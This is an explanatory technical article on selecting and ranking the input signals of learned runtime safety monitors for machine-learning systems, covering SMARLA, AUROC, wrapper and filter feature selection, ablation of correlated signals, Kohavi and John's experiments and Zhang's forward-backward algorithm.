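# Choosing the input signals of learned safety monitors, and ranking them by ablation when they are correlated

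## What a learned safety monitor reads, and two questions about its inputs

A learned safety monitor is a trained model that runs beside another system, reads signals from it, and warns when that system is failing or about to do harm. The monitored system may be a car's steering network, a robot, a software agent or a language model. Each quantity the monitor reads is an input signal, such as a speed, a step count, a confidence score or a block of numbers from inside a neural network.

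Engineers had monitors long before they had machine learning. In the older kind, an expert writes down a property that must always hold, and a checker tests it while the system runs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, explain where this runs out. A neural network that interprets camera images often has no second instrument against which to check its answer, and a rule about the value of one neuron means little to a safety engineer. So designers learn the monitor from data. They collect runs of the system, label each run safe or unsafe, and fit a model that predicts the label from the signals. (Some detectors skip the labels and flag any input that looks unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues regard that as a rough proxy at best, because a network can handle a strange input well and fail on an ordinary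 one.)

Designers usually have more candidate signals than they can use, so they search for a good set and then rank the signals in it by importance. The search can fit noise, and the ranking can be wrong when signals are correlated.

### From signals to an alarm

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. One of its test systems is Cart-Pole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. A run counts as unsafe if the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. In every state, the agent computes a Q-value for each possible action, an estimate of the total reward that would follow if it took that action.

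SMARLA reads only these Q-values, dividing each one by a fixed width and rounding up. With the width of 0.11 chosen for Cart-Pole, Q-values of 1.00 and 1.05 both become 10, and 1.12 becomes 11. States with the same rounded Q-value for every action are grouped into one abstract state, which reduces 424,962 observed states to 1,659 abstract ones. The monitor's input is then a row of 1,659 ones and zeros that records which abstract states the agent has visited so far in the run, but not the order of the visits.

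This row is the input to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each trained on a different random resample of the training data. The team trained the forest on 2,200 runs, 215 of them unsafe. At each time step, the forest averages the trees' predictions to estimate the probability that the run will end badly.

To turn the probability into an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold, which here was 50%. The team also tried applying that threshold to the upper or lower edge of a confidence band, which they computed from the disagreement among the trees. They compared the three rules in 1,000 test runs of Cart-Pole, using the same forest and signals. The upper edge crossed 50% at step 41 on average, in time to catch all 99 violations, but raised 11 false alarms. The probability itself crossed at step 49 and raised 2 false alarms, and the lower edge crossed at step 57 and raised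 none.

Q-values come from the agent's own decision-making, and an outsider may not have access to them. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a monitor that works without them. The monitor watches two simulated vehicles, an aircraft that taxis along a runway and a car that keeps its lane, each steered by a neural network that interprets camera images. It reads the network's recent outputs, the conditions of the run (for the aircraft, time of day, cloud cover, starting position and starting heading) and the recent history of a safety metric. For the aircraft, this metric is the distance from the centreline minus the permitted 5 metres. It is −1.2 at 3.8 metres and +0.2, a violation, at 5.2 metres.

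The monitor forecasts a distribution for this number over the next three seconds, about the time a person needs to take over. A designer chooses which value from the distribution to use, such as the median or a pessimistic value that the model gives only a 0.5% chance of being exceeded. The alarm goes off if the chosen value reaches zero at any point in those three seconds, so the choice acts as a threshold. With the median, the most accurate of the four forecasting models, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, missed 729 violations of the aircraft's centreline rule and raised 348 false alarms, on average over 30 trainings. With the pessimistic value, it missed 17 and raised 4,026.

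### What a monitor can read, and why it does not read everything

Candidate signals come in five rough kinds:

- observations of the world, such as camera images, weather or the positions of other vehicles;
- outputs of the system, such as a steering angle, or an object detector's label that flips from one frame to the next;
- uncertainty scores, such as the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer, or the entropy of its answers, which is high when the probability spreads over many of them;
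- internal activations, the numbers that the units of a neural network produce on the way to an answer;
- execution history, such as the number of steps so far, earlier errors, or the list of states that SMARLA keeps.

The same raw quantity can be given to a monitor in different forms. On a third test system, a simulated car on a three-lane highway, SMARLA did worse than on Cart-Pole, and Zolfagharian and colleagues suspected that the ones and zeros carried too little information. They replaced them with counts of how often the agent had visited each abstract state, and also rounded the Q-values more coarsely. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations caught, had levelled off at about 85%. After both changes, it reached 91.9% by step 20. But false alarms under the upper-edge rule rose from 46 to 67, so whether the richer signal was better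 depends on whether false alarms or missed violations do more harm.

The first problem with giving the monitor every available input and letting training pick the useful ones is that failures are scarce. The Cart-Pole monitor had 1,659 inputs and only 215 unsafe runs to learn from, nearly eight inputs per failure. With that many inputs, some will correlate with the failures by chance. As the team made the rounding finer, which multiplies the inputs, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. They attributed the fall to the difficulty of learning from so many abstract states.

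A monitor also needs memory, computation and time to run. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners who work on critical applications of machine learning. One of them said that a monitor in a car has to use very little memory and computation, and might even need its own device. Three of the four forecasting models that Sharifi and colleagues tested needed about 2 milliseconds per forecast. The fourth, DeepAR, took up to 10 milliseconds to forecast twelve seconds ahead, which is as long as the entire control cycle allowed in one competition for driverless racing cars.

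A signal may also be missing once the system is in use. One interviewee treated a component as a black box because the supplier would not disclose its details, so a monitor could not use the component's internal activations, even if they had proved useful in the laboratory. A simulator provides the aircraft's exact distance from the centreline, but a real aircraft has to calculate it from satellite positioning, which can have gaps and errors.

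Someone also has to act on the alarm and may have to justify it afterwards. The practitioners in Heyn and colleagues' study already struggled to say whether a fault lay in classification, planning or execution. A monitor that uses a few signals the operator recognises gives them a much better starting point for finding the fault than a forest over 1,659 bundles of Q-values.

### Counting a monitor's errors

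To compare one set of signals with another, a designer needs a score for the monitor. Suppose a monitor gives one of four scores to each of 110 runs, 10 unsafe and 100 safe:

| Monitor's score | Unsafe runs | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 100 |

With a threshold of 0.6, a score of 0.6 or more sets off the alarm. The monitor catches 8 of the 10 unsafe runs, and the other 2 are missed detections. It also flags 10 of the 100 safe runs, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the false-alarm rate to 2%, but the monitor then misses half of the unsafe runs.

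AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares monitors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of unsafe runs caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that the monitor scores a random unsafe run above a random safe one, with a tie counting as half. The table has 10 × 100 = 1,000 such pairs. Each of the five unsafe runs at 0.9 scores above 98 safe runs and ties with 2, which counts as 99, so the five contribute 495. The three at 0.6 contribute 94 each, or 282 in total. The one at 0.3 contributes 80 and the one at 0.1 contributes 35. The sum is 892, so the AUROC is 892/1,000 = 0.892. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5, and one below 0.5 tends to give safe runs the higher scores.

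AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unsafe runs are, so it can make a monitor look better than it is. If we multiplied the safe runs by ten and kept the unsafe runs the same, the AUROC would stay at 0.892, but at the 0.6 threshold there would be 8 correct alarms and 100 false ones. An operator will soon stop looking at alarms if 93% of them are false. Plain accuracy is even more misleading. In SMARLA's highway test, 59 of 1,000 runs ended in a collision, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right 94.1% of the time.

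In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) prefer scoring the consequences of a monitor's errors to counting the errors. A missed detection reduces safety and a false alarm reduces availability, the system's ability to do its job, but not all misses are equally dangerous. Failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement is rarely as dangerous as failing to detect one in the road. Designers still usually use counts when choosing signals, partly because consequences are much harder to estimate.

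### Searching for a set of signals

Selection methods fall into three families. Filter methods score the signals against the label before any monitor is trained, usually one signal at a time with a measure such as correlation, and keep the highest-scoring ones. Wrapper methods train the monitor on different candidate sets of signals and compare the results. Embedded methods select signals during training. For example, the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large weights, sets many weights to exactly zero, and a decision tree leaves out any signal it never splits on.

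The search for SMARLA's rounding width was a small wrapper, although it compared versions of one signal rather than different signals. The team trained forests at many widths on about 70% of the runs and compared their F1 scores on the other 30%. Data used for such comparisons are called selection data, while test data are runs that have not influenced any choice. The winner's score on selection data tends to overstate its performance, because it may have won partly by luck.

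Wrappers take a lot of computation because they train a separate monitor for each set of signals they try. Twenty candidate signals form 1,048,576 possible sets, so Kohavi and John, who made the wrapper well known in the 1990s, searched step by step. Forward selection starts with no signals and, at each step, adds the one that improves the score most. With twenty candidates, it trains at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 monitors. Backward elimination starts with all twenty and, at each step, removes the one whose removal lowers the score least. Forward-backward selection can both add and remove signals, so it can later drop a signal that looked good early on.

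The direction of the search matters when signals are informative only in combination. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two independent coin flips and a label that is 1 exactly when the coins differ. The two coins together determine the label, but knowing only one leaves it equally likely to be 0 or 1. Forward selection may therefore stop immediately, because adding either coin alone brings no gain. Backward elimination starts with both coins, and removing either one reduces accuracy to chance. However, its first monitor has to learn from every signal at once, which is difficult when few failures have been recorded.

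### Taking a signal away

Ablation means removing or scrambling an input signal and measuring how much worse the monitor performs. The crudest method sets the signal to zero, or to its average, without retraining the monitor. Permute-and-predict also involves no retraining, but it shuffles the signal's values across runs, so that each run gets a real value from another run. Drop-and-retrain deletes the signal and trains a new monitor without it; statisticians call this LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". Group ablation removes several related signals together, using any of these methods.

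Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) point out in *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for these measurements, that permuting takes little compute because the same trained model can be used for every signal, while retraining needs a new model each time, and preferably several if the training involves chance. They also warn that permuting breaks a signal's tie to the other signals as well as to the label, so the monitor may face combinations of values that never occur.

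Comparing two different models is not ablation, even if one of them lacks a signal. DeepAR, the slow forecaster in Sharifi and colleagues' study, cannot take in the steering network's outputs, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer can. On the aircraft's centreline rule, at the most pessimistic setting, 71% of DeepAR's alarms were correct, against 92% of the Temporal Fusion Transformer's. But the two models also build their forecasts differently, and DeepAR had the best results for forecasts twelve seconds ahead, so these figures don't show how much difference the missing signal made.

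### Two thermometers in one room

The question of which signals are important can mean which signals a particular trained monitor uses, or what information each signal carries about the danger, regardless of how any monitor uses it. *True to the Model or True to the Data? (2020)* gives an example of each. Applicants who face a model's decision want to know why the model made its prediction. Scientists with gene-activity data want to find the genes that matter in nature, and the model is only a means to that.

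Two thermometers, A and B, sit side by side in a room full of computers and always agree to within a tenth of a degree. A designer trains a small decision tree to warn of overheating, and the tree happens to split on A and never on B, perhaps because the software breaks near-ties in favour of the first column. Which thermometer is important?

How much a monitor uses a signal is a different question from how much information the signal carries. This monitor uses only A, so shuffling A's readings makes it worthless and shuffling B's changes no alarms. But A and B are almost equally informative, and the tree would have split on B if the columns had been swapped. *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* uses this accident of column order in its argument that no ranking of strongly correlated signals can have every property one would want.

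The question about information can itself mean two things. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor with several biomarkers, who may want to know which of them are associated with a disease, or whether a given test is still necessary once the others are in. For the thermometers, these two questions have very different answers. Either thermometer alone gives the designer nearly all the information there is about the heat, so adding the other helps very little. If the designer drops A and retrains, the new tree uses B and does just as well, and the same happens with A if B is dropped instead. A designer who relied on these two trials would conclude that neither thermometer matters, and would discover the mistake on removing both. With a third signal, the same effect can reverse a ranking.

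A monitor can also use a signal that carries no information about the danger. Suppose the danger is a water leak unrelated to temperature, and training has left the monitor with a useless term, thermometer A's reading minus B's. While the thermometers agree, the term is close to zero and does no harm. Shuffling A's readings makes the term vary widely, and the score with it, so A appears to matter a great deal. Ewald and colleagues analyze a case like this in which the two signals are identical and unrelated to the target. Shuffling one of them raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3.

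Burk and colleagues place a third target, the training procedure, between the single monitor and the world. If the overheating tree is trained a hundred times on fresh data, with near-ties broken at random, it will split on A about half the time and on B the rest. Averaged over the hundred trees, the thermometers are equally important. That describes the procedure fairly, even though each tree relies on only one thermometer. A technician who needs to know which broken sensor would disable the monitor now running has to examine that monitor. An engineer deciding whether the next room needs a second thermometer would learn little from that monitor, and should retrain without the second thermometer.

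## Kohavi and John's wrapper experiments, and a greedy search in content moderation

Retraining a monitor without one signal, to find out whether that signal is necessary, is a single step of a wrapper. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, chained such steps into a search and tested it on fourteen datasets, eight real and six artificial. None came from a safety monitor, but the procedure carries over unchanged because it treats the learning algorithm as a black box. The search gives the algorithm a set of inputs and uses only the estimated accuracy of the resulting classifier.

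### The search, step by step

A string of ones and zeros represents each possible set of inputs, with one digit per candidate. With four candidates, 0110 is the set containing the second and third. The search moves between sets by adding or deleting one input, so 0110 has four neighbours: 1110, 0010, 0100 and 0111.

Kohavi and John scored each set by five-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, tested on each part after training on the other four, and averaged the five accuracies. On small datasets this average is noisy, so they repeated the procedure up to five times, stopping sooner if the standard deviation of the estimate fell to 1%. They also subtracted 0.1 percentage points for each input in the set, so that the smaller of two equally accurate sets scored higher.

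The simplest search is hill-climbing. It scores all the neighbours of the current set, moves to the best one if that scores higher than the current set, and otherwise stops. It can therefore stop at a set that scores higher than all its neighbours but lower than some set two steps away.

Best-first search can back out of such a dead end. It keeps a list of every set it has scored but not yet expanded, where expanding a set means scoring its neighbours. At each step it expands the highest-scoring set on the list, even if that set scores lower than the best one found so far. Kohavi and John stopped the search after five expansions in a row failed to improve the best score by more than 0.1 points.

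All these scores come from the data used for selection, so Kohavi and John measured final accuracy on cases the search had never used. Some earlier researchers had skipped this precaution.

### Strong and weak relevance

Choosing inputs by their relevance to the label requires a definition of relevance. Kohavi and John found that existing definitions gave odd results when inputs duplicated one another, so they defined two kinds of relevance. Let Y be the label, X one input and S all the other inputs.

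- X is strongly relevant if P(Y | X, S) ≠ P(Y | S) for some combination of values that can occur. Even someone who knows all the other inputs would learn something from X.
- X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but P(Y | X, S′) ≠ P(Y | S′) for some smaller set S′ taken from S. X tells us something only while certain other inputs are missing.
- Any other input is irrelevant.

Kohavi and John's example has five binary inputs. X4 is always the opposite of X2, X5 is always the opposite of X3, and the label is 1 exactly when X1 and X2 differ. X1 is strongly relevant because nothing can replace it. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because each can replace the other, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant. Two thermometers that agreed exactly would also be weakly relevant. Dropping one signal and retraining can only reveal strong relevance, which is why neither thermometer looked important in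 that test.

These definitions describe an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities. A real learner has limited data and can express only certain kinds of rule, so its best set of inputs may leave out relevant ones. Suppose the label is 1 when X1 and X2 are both 1, or when X3 is 1. All three inputs are strongly relevant. But if the learner can only build rules that join conditions with "and", its best rule is X3 alone, which is right for seven of the eight combinations. Adding X1 or X2 makes the rule less accurate.

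An irrelevant input can also belong in the best set. An input that always equals 1 carries no information, but a linear classifier whose threshold is fixed at zero needs it, because the weight on that input acts as an adjustable threshold.

The example that surprised me most involves naive Bayes, a learner that combines evidence from its inputs as if they were independent once the label is known.

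In one example, a label is 1 when at least three of seven binary inputs are on. Naive Bayes trained on all 128 possible cases wrongly predicts 1 in the 21 cases where exactly two inputs are on, so its accuracy is 83.59%. If the designer removes any one input, six of those 21 cases have only one remaining input on, and naive Bayes classifies them correctly. Accuracy rises to 88.28%. A filter that scores inputs one at a time gives all seven the same score, so it cannot select six and drop the other.

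### Corral: a decoy that forward search takes first

Corral is an artificial dataset with 32 training cases and six binary inputs. The label is 1 if inputs A0 and A1 are both 1, or if inputs B0 and B1 are both 1. A fifth input is random. The sixth, named "correlated", agrees with the label 75% of the time. It is only weakly relevant, because the first four inputs determine the label.

Calculating the best accuracy that each set of inputs allows shows the trap. The calculation assumes that all 16 combinations of the A and B inputs are equally common, and that the correlated input is right 75% of the time for each combination.

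| Inputs in the set | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.25% |
| A0 | 68.75% |
| Correlated | 75% |
| Correlated, A0 | 75% |
| Correlated, A0, A1 | 81.25% |
| Correlated, A0, A1, B0 | 90.6% |
| A0, A1, B0, B1 | 100% |

The label is 0 for nine of the 16 combinations, so a classifier with no inputs scores 9/16. With A0 alone, the best rule is to predict the value of A0. This is right for five of the eight combinations where A0 is 1 and six of the eight where A0 is 0, for a score of 11/16. By symmetry, each of the other three inputs also scores 11/16 alone. The correlated input scores higher than any of these four, so forward search selects it first.

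Adding A0 to the correlated input then does not improve accuracy. In a set of 64 cases, with four for each combination, following the correlated input is right for 24 of the 32 cases with A0 = 1 and 24 of the 32 with A0 = 0. Always predicting 0 when A0 = 0 does no better. The total stays at 48 out of 64, and the penalty for an extra input slightly lowers the score. Hill-climbing therefore stops with the correlated input alone, as it did in Kohavi and John's experiment, where it scored 75% on the test cases.

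Best-first search goes on to expand the pair it has just scored, although the pair is no improvement. A third input raises the accuracy to 81.25%, and more gains follow until all four A and B inputs are in. Deleting the correlated input then costs nothing and saves the penalty. Backward elimination has an easier time. It starts with all six inputs, and only the random and correlated ones can go without loss. With ID3, a decision-tree learner that grows its tree in full, both searches found the right four inputs and scored 100%. (ID3 without any selection also scored 100%, but only because a clean-up step in the software happened to replace the bad first split.)

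The right four inputs were not best for every learner. Naive Bayes was 90.62% accurate with the correlated input and 87.50% without it. C4.5, which grows a tree and then prunes branches supported by too little data, built the correct tree from the four inputs but pruned it back because 32 cases were too few for its pruning rule. The search for C4.5 selected the two A inputs, which gave an accuracy of 81.25%.

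Best-first search can get stuck too. In another artificial dataset, the label follows the three-of-seven rule, but there are ten inputs, and a model given only one or two of them does no better than always guessing the more common label. Forward best-first search stopped without selecting any inputs. It found the right seven only when Kohavi and John raised the limit on consecutive expansions without improvement from five to 29, whereas backward search with ID3 found them with the usual limit of five.

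### Accuracy and set size on the real datasets

On the eight real datasets, such traps mattered much less. Forward hill-climbing raised ID3's average accuracy from 84.53% to 86.67%, with a gain on every dataset, and best-first search did no better, at 86.64%. The selected sets of inputs were small. ID3 kept an average of 2.8 inputs out of 22 on a dataset about colic in horses, and 11 out of 180 on one about DNA sequences. Naive Bayes also kept 11 of the DNA inputs, nine of them the same as ID3's. Selection reduced the number of inputs naive Bayes used but did not improve its average accuracy over the eight datasets, which went from 87.94% to 87.90%.

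Kohavi and John then compared a backward best-first wrapper with Relieved-F, a filter that compares each case with its nearest neighbours and favours inputs that differ between the classes but not within them. These are average accuracies on the eight real datasets:

| Learner | All inputs | Relieved-F filter | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID3 | 84.53% | 83.65% | 85.34% |
| C4.5 | 86.51% | 85.67% | 87.27% |
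| Naive Bayes | 87.94% | 86.16% | 88.68% |

The wrapper's average gains were uneven and less than one percentage point. C4.5 improved significantly on two datasets and got significantly worse on none. Naive Bayes's accuracy rose from 93.34% to 96.12% on the DNA data but fell from 97.00% to 96.00% on breast cancer, where the search had chosen feature sets whose selection scores overstated their accuracy.

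The filter did worse on average than no selection. It cut the number of inputs by 30% on average over the fourteen datasets, but it is designed to keep every relevant input, even redundant ones, and it kept 178 of the 180 DNA inputs. It could still beat the wrapper where every input was either essential or useless. On the three-of-seven data, C4.5 scored 91.41% with the filter and 85.16% with the wrapper.

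Starting from the full set also had a drawback. On the DNA data, ID3's backward search stopped at 36 inputs with 91.23% accuracy, while the forward search found 11 inputs that gave 94.27%. The smaller set also had a higher selection score, but the backward search never reached it.

### What the search costs

If a forward pass over 40 candidate signals continues until it has added them all, it trains 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 monitors, or 4,100 with five-fold cross-validation. If each training takes a minute, those 4,100 take just under three days on one machine. There are 2⁴⁰ possible sets of signals, about 1.1 trillion, and training one monitor on each would take the same machine about two million years.

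A forward search usually stops long before it has added all 40 signals. If it stops at five, it has scored 40 + 39 + 38 + 37 + 36 sets to choose them and 35 more to test whether a sixth helps. That is 225 sets, or 1,125 trainings at five per set. Repeating the cross-validation or allowing deletions adds more trainings.

Backward search tries as many sets but trains on far more inputs at a time. To reduce the computation, Kohavi and John let the search combine several changes at once. After scoring each change on its own, it tries the best two together, then the best three, and continues for as long as the score rises. On the DNA data with C4.5, this search scored 3,555 sets. Removing one input at a time would have meant scoring 30,240 sets just to get down to the 12 inputs the search chose. Even so, the search ran for 46 hours on a 1990s workstation, where a single C4.5 training run took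 about a minute and a half.

### Filters and a wrapper on highway driving

A driving study is closer to monitoring and has much more data. In *Teaching Vehicles to Anticipate*, Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict whether a car on a highway would change lanes to the left, change to the right or stay in its lane over the next five seconds. They had about a hundred candidate signals, including the distances and speeds of surrounding vehicles, the car's sideways speed, the lane markings and the wiper setting.

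They compared the full set with three selected ones. The simplest filter kept the 40 signals whose correlation with the time to the next lane change passed a threshold of 0.15. The other filter, correlation-based feature selection, scores a whole set of n signals by its merit:

merit = n·r / √(n + n(n − 1)·q)

Here r is the average correlation of the signals with the target and q is their average correlation with each other. One signal with r = 0.5 has a merit of 0.5. Adding a perfect copy of it leaves the merit at 0.5, while adding an equally good but uncorrelated signal raises it to 0.71. So, unlike the threshold, the formula penalizes redundancy. This filter kept 29 signals.

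The wrapper used backward elimination, separately for naive Bayes and for a small neural network. It tried about 5,000 sets of signals, so the team saved time by training on one block of data and scoring on another instead of cross-validating. They did not wrap the random forest, because it already selects signals as it trains. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of cases classified correctly in each class, averaged over the three classes. The team did not use the test data to select signals.

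| Learner | All signals | Correlation threshold | Correlation-based selection | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.651 | 0.772 (48 signals) |
| Neural network | 0.822 | 0.831 | 0.798 | 0.831 (24 signals) |
| Random forest | 0.838 | 0.834 | 0.799 | Not tried |

The wrapper helped naive Bayes a great deal, as expected, since naive Bayes counts correlated signals as separate evidence. With the neural network, the wrapper only matched the crude threshold, though it used 24 signals instead of 40. The filter that penalizes redundancy came last with every learner. Wirthmüller and colleagues note that both filters miss signals that help only in combination, and that the merit formula assumes the signals are not strongly correlated.

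The random forest using every signal gave the best result. The team suggest that the choice of learner mattered more than the choice of signals because they had so much data, roughly 90,000 samples per class in each block. The Cart-Pole monitor, by contrast, had only 215 unsafe runs.

### Adding and removing blocks of signals

A designer with hundreds of signals can reduce the computation a search needs by adding or removing them in blocks. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, did this with 753 signals about Reddit users, grouped into 69 blocks such as punctuation, insults or the times at which a user posts. The blocks can still be combined into 2⁶⁹ different sets, about 6 × 10²⁰.

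Their model estimates how users respond to moderation, in this case Reddit's ban of a large number of communities in June 2020. It uses what about 16,500 users wrote before the ban to estimate what share of a group will greatly reduce, moderately reduce, maintain, moderately increase or greatly increase their activity afterwards. Separate models do the same for the toxicity of users' comments and the diversity of the communities they take part in. None of these models is a run-time alarm, since none flags individual users or monitors a system for failure.

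The loss measures how far the estimated shares are from the true ones, and it grows with the distance between the confused classes. Wrongly moving 10% of users from "greatly reduced" to "greatly increased" gives a loss of 0.1, while moving them to the neighbouring class gives 0.025. The team averaged this loss over 1,000 test groups and 16 sizes of training set.

The search has four stages:

1. It scores nine broad families of blocks separately, and then all the blocks together, and starts from whichever has the lowest loss. For activity and toxicity, the winner was the family of the same name. For diversity, it was the full set.
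2. It scores each of the 69 blocks alone and sorts them from worst to best. Weak blocks come up for testing first.
3. It goes through the sorted list for up to three rounds. If a block is in the current set, the search tries removing it, and if not, it tries adding it. It keeps any change that lowers the loss and undoes the rest.
4. Later rounds test only removals. The search ends after a full round without improvement.

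Unlike Kohavi and John's hill-climbing, this search accepts an improvement as soon as it finds one, without first comparing all the alternatives. One round of 69 tests can therefore change many blocks instead of one, but the result may depend on the order of testing.

| Target | Blocks kept, out of 69 | Fall in loss against all 69 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 22 | 17.20% |
| Toxicity | 10 | 24.54% |
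| Diversity | 25 | 20.01% |

(The paper's text gives 23.76% for toxicity and 18.15% for diversity, but the losses in its table work out to the figures above.) Part of the fall came from the choice of starting point, because the activity family alone already had a lower loss than the full set. Adding and removing blocks cut that loss by a further 12.9%, and by a further 14.5% for toxicity. Tessa and colleagues don't describe holding back a separate group of users from the search, so these are the scores used to choose the blocks, and they are probably somewhat better than scores on new users would be.

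Four blocks survived for all three targets: punctuation, toxicity, mentions and links, and trends (whether a user's activity and toxicity were rising or falling before the ban). A third of the blocks did not survive for any target.

The team then removed each surviving block in turn. Removing trends raised the error in estimating activity by 19.8%, more than the increases for the other 21 blocks put together. But trends had ranked only 16th out of 69 when the team scored each block alone, so a filter that kept the ten best individual blocks would have discarded it.

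Removing most of the other blocks made little difference, which the team took to mean that many blocks are only weakly informative. Redundant blocks could produce the same result, as the two thermometers did. The insult and toxicity blocks come from the same text classifier, and the insult block alone predicted changes in toxicity slightly better than the toxicity block alone. In the final model, though, removing the toxicity block raised the error by 11.4%, more than removing any other block.

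## Zhang's forward-backward algorithm: when greedy selection finds the right signals

The later rounds of Tessa and colleagues' search tested only removals, so it could end at a set that one more block would have improved. Kohavi and John's hill-climbing tested additions too, and on Corral it still stopped with the decoy alone. Both searches "converged", but the word can mean three things:

- the search stops;
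- it stops at a set that no single addition or removal would improve;
- it finds the best set of its size, or the set of signals that really determines the label.

### What a fixed score guarantees

A pool of candidate signals has a finite number of subsets. If each subset has a fixed score and the search moves only to subsets with strictly higher scores, it never returns to an earlier subset and must eventually stop. If it also tries adding each unused signal and removing each used one before it stops, no one addition or removal can improve the final subset's score. Both results hold for any kind of monitor.

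The final set may still be a poor one. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2017), in *Forward-Backward Selection with Early Dropping*, call a set minimal when no single addition or removal improves it. If the label records whether two fair coins differ, the empty set is minimal, because neither coin alone helps predict the label, although the two together determine it.

The improvement has to be strict. If a search accepts ties, it can add a duplicate thermometer, remove it and add it again forever. The scoring rule also has to stay fixed, and redrawing the cross-validation folds at each step changes it. Suppose a useless signal leaves the monitor's true accuracy at 90%. On one set of folds the monitor scores 90.2% with the signal and 89.9% without it, so the search adds it. On the next set the scores are reversed, so the search removes the signal and is back where it started.

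Such a search may go on for a very long time. Suppose there are twenty useless candidates and each has an independent, even chance of appearing to help. The search stops only when none of them appears to help, and the chance of that at each step is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Drawing the folds once, fixing any randomness in training, and storing each set's score ensures that the search stops, though it may still select signals that help only by chance on those folds.

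### A decoy made from two good signals

Suppose the load on a robot's joint, y, is the sum of two independent forces, x1 and x2, each with a variance of 1. A third signal, x3, comes from a gauge that picks up both forces and some noise: x3 = 0.6 x1 + 0.6 x2 + noise. The noise has a variance of 0.28, so x3 also has a variance of 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28 = 1.

R² is the share of the variance of y that a linear fit explains. The variance of y is 2. The covariance of x3 with y is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so x3 alone gives an R² of 1.2²/2 = 0.72. The covariance of x1 with y is 1, so x1 alone gives an R² of 1²/2 = 0.5.

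With x1 and x3 together, x1 leaves only x2 to explain. The part of x3 that x1 doesn't account for is 0.6 x2 plus the noise. This part has a variance of 0.36 + 0.28 = 0.64, so it explains 0.6²/0.64 = 0.5625 of the variance of x2. The R² is therefore (1 + 0.5625)/2 = 0.78.

| Signals in the set | R² |
|---|---|
| x1, or x2 | 0.50 |
| x3 | 0.72 |
| x1 and x3, or x2 and x3 | 0.78 |
| x1 and x2 | 1.00 |
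| All three | 1.00 |

Forward selection takes x3 first, then x1 (x2 would do equally well), then x2. x3 becomes useless only once both x1 and x2 are selected, and forward selection cannot remove it. If the designer allows only two signals, the search ends with x3 and x1 and misses the perfect pair, x1 and x2. If the designer stops the search when the gain falls below 0.1, it ends with x3 alone, because the second signal adds only 0.06, even though the third would have added 0.22.

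The lasso has trouble with this example too. It keeps x3 at any penalty above zero, because it can drop x3 only if the weights on x1 and x2 for predicting x3 add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 1.2.

### The algorithm

Zhang's 2008 paper *Adaptive Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithm for Sparse Learning with Linear Models* used a decoy of this kind to show why forward selection needs a way to correct its early choices. Backward elimination can fail when there are many more signals than runs. With 500 signals and 50 runs, for example, a linear model can usually fit the data perfectly even after any one signal is removed, so comparing the fits doesn't show which signals matter.

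Standard statistics packages already both added and removed signals, using a fixed threshold for each. Zhang objected that a low removal threshold leaves the decoys in, while a high one removes good signals. His algorithm, FoBa, sets the removal threshold from the gains the search has made so far. In the pseudocode below, R is the loss on the training data, k is the number of signals in the set F, and ε is the smallest gain that justifies adding a signal.

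```
F = empty set, all weights = 0, k = 0
repeat:
    # forward step
    find the signal outside F that lowers R most
        when the other weights stay as they are
    add it to F, refit all the weights in F, k = k + 1
    gain[k] = R before the addition - R after refitting
    if gain[k] <= ε: undo the addition and stop

    # backward steps
    repeat:
        find the signal in F that raises R least
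            when its weight becomes 0 and the others stay
        cost = that rise in R
        if cost > gain[k] / 2: leave this inner loop
        remove the signal, refit the weights, k = k - 1
```

On the robot's joint, let the loss be 1 − R² and let ε be 0.05. FoBa adds x3 for a gain of 0.72, then x1 for a gain of 0.06. Removing either would raise the loss by at least 0.06, which is more than half of the latest gain, so both stay. FoBa then adds x2 for a gain of 0.22. The refitted weights are 1 for x1, 1 for x2 and 0 for x3, so FoBa removes x3 without raising the loss. With two signals left, the limit for the next removal is 0.03, half the gain recorded for the second signal. Removing x1 or x2 would raise the loss by 0.5, so both stay. Adding x3 again would gain nothing, so the search stops with the right pair.

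The backward steps don't help if the search stops too early. With ε at 0.1, FoBa stops at x3 alone, just as forward selection does. A designer who can use only two signals has to let the search reach three before it can find the right two. In his experiments, Zhang avoided choosing ε by letting the search make five times as many moves as the largest number of signals he wanted, then keeping the best set of each size it had reached.

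The search can also go past its target by alternating forward and backward steps on a fixed schedule. In *Stepwise regression for unsupervised learning*, Landy (2017) takes a set number of steps forward and then one fewer back, so each round adds one signal overall. His method uses no label and looks for signals that predict all the others, but the schedule also works on the robot's joint. With two steps forward and one back, the first round adds x3 and x1 and removes x1, and the second adds x1 and x2 and removes x3, leaving x1 and x2.

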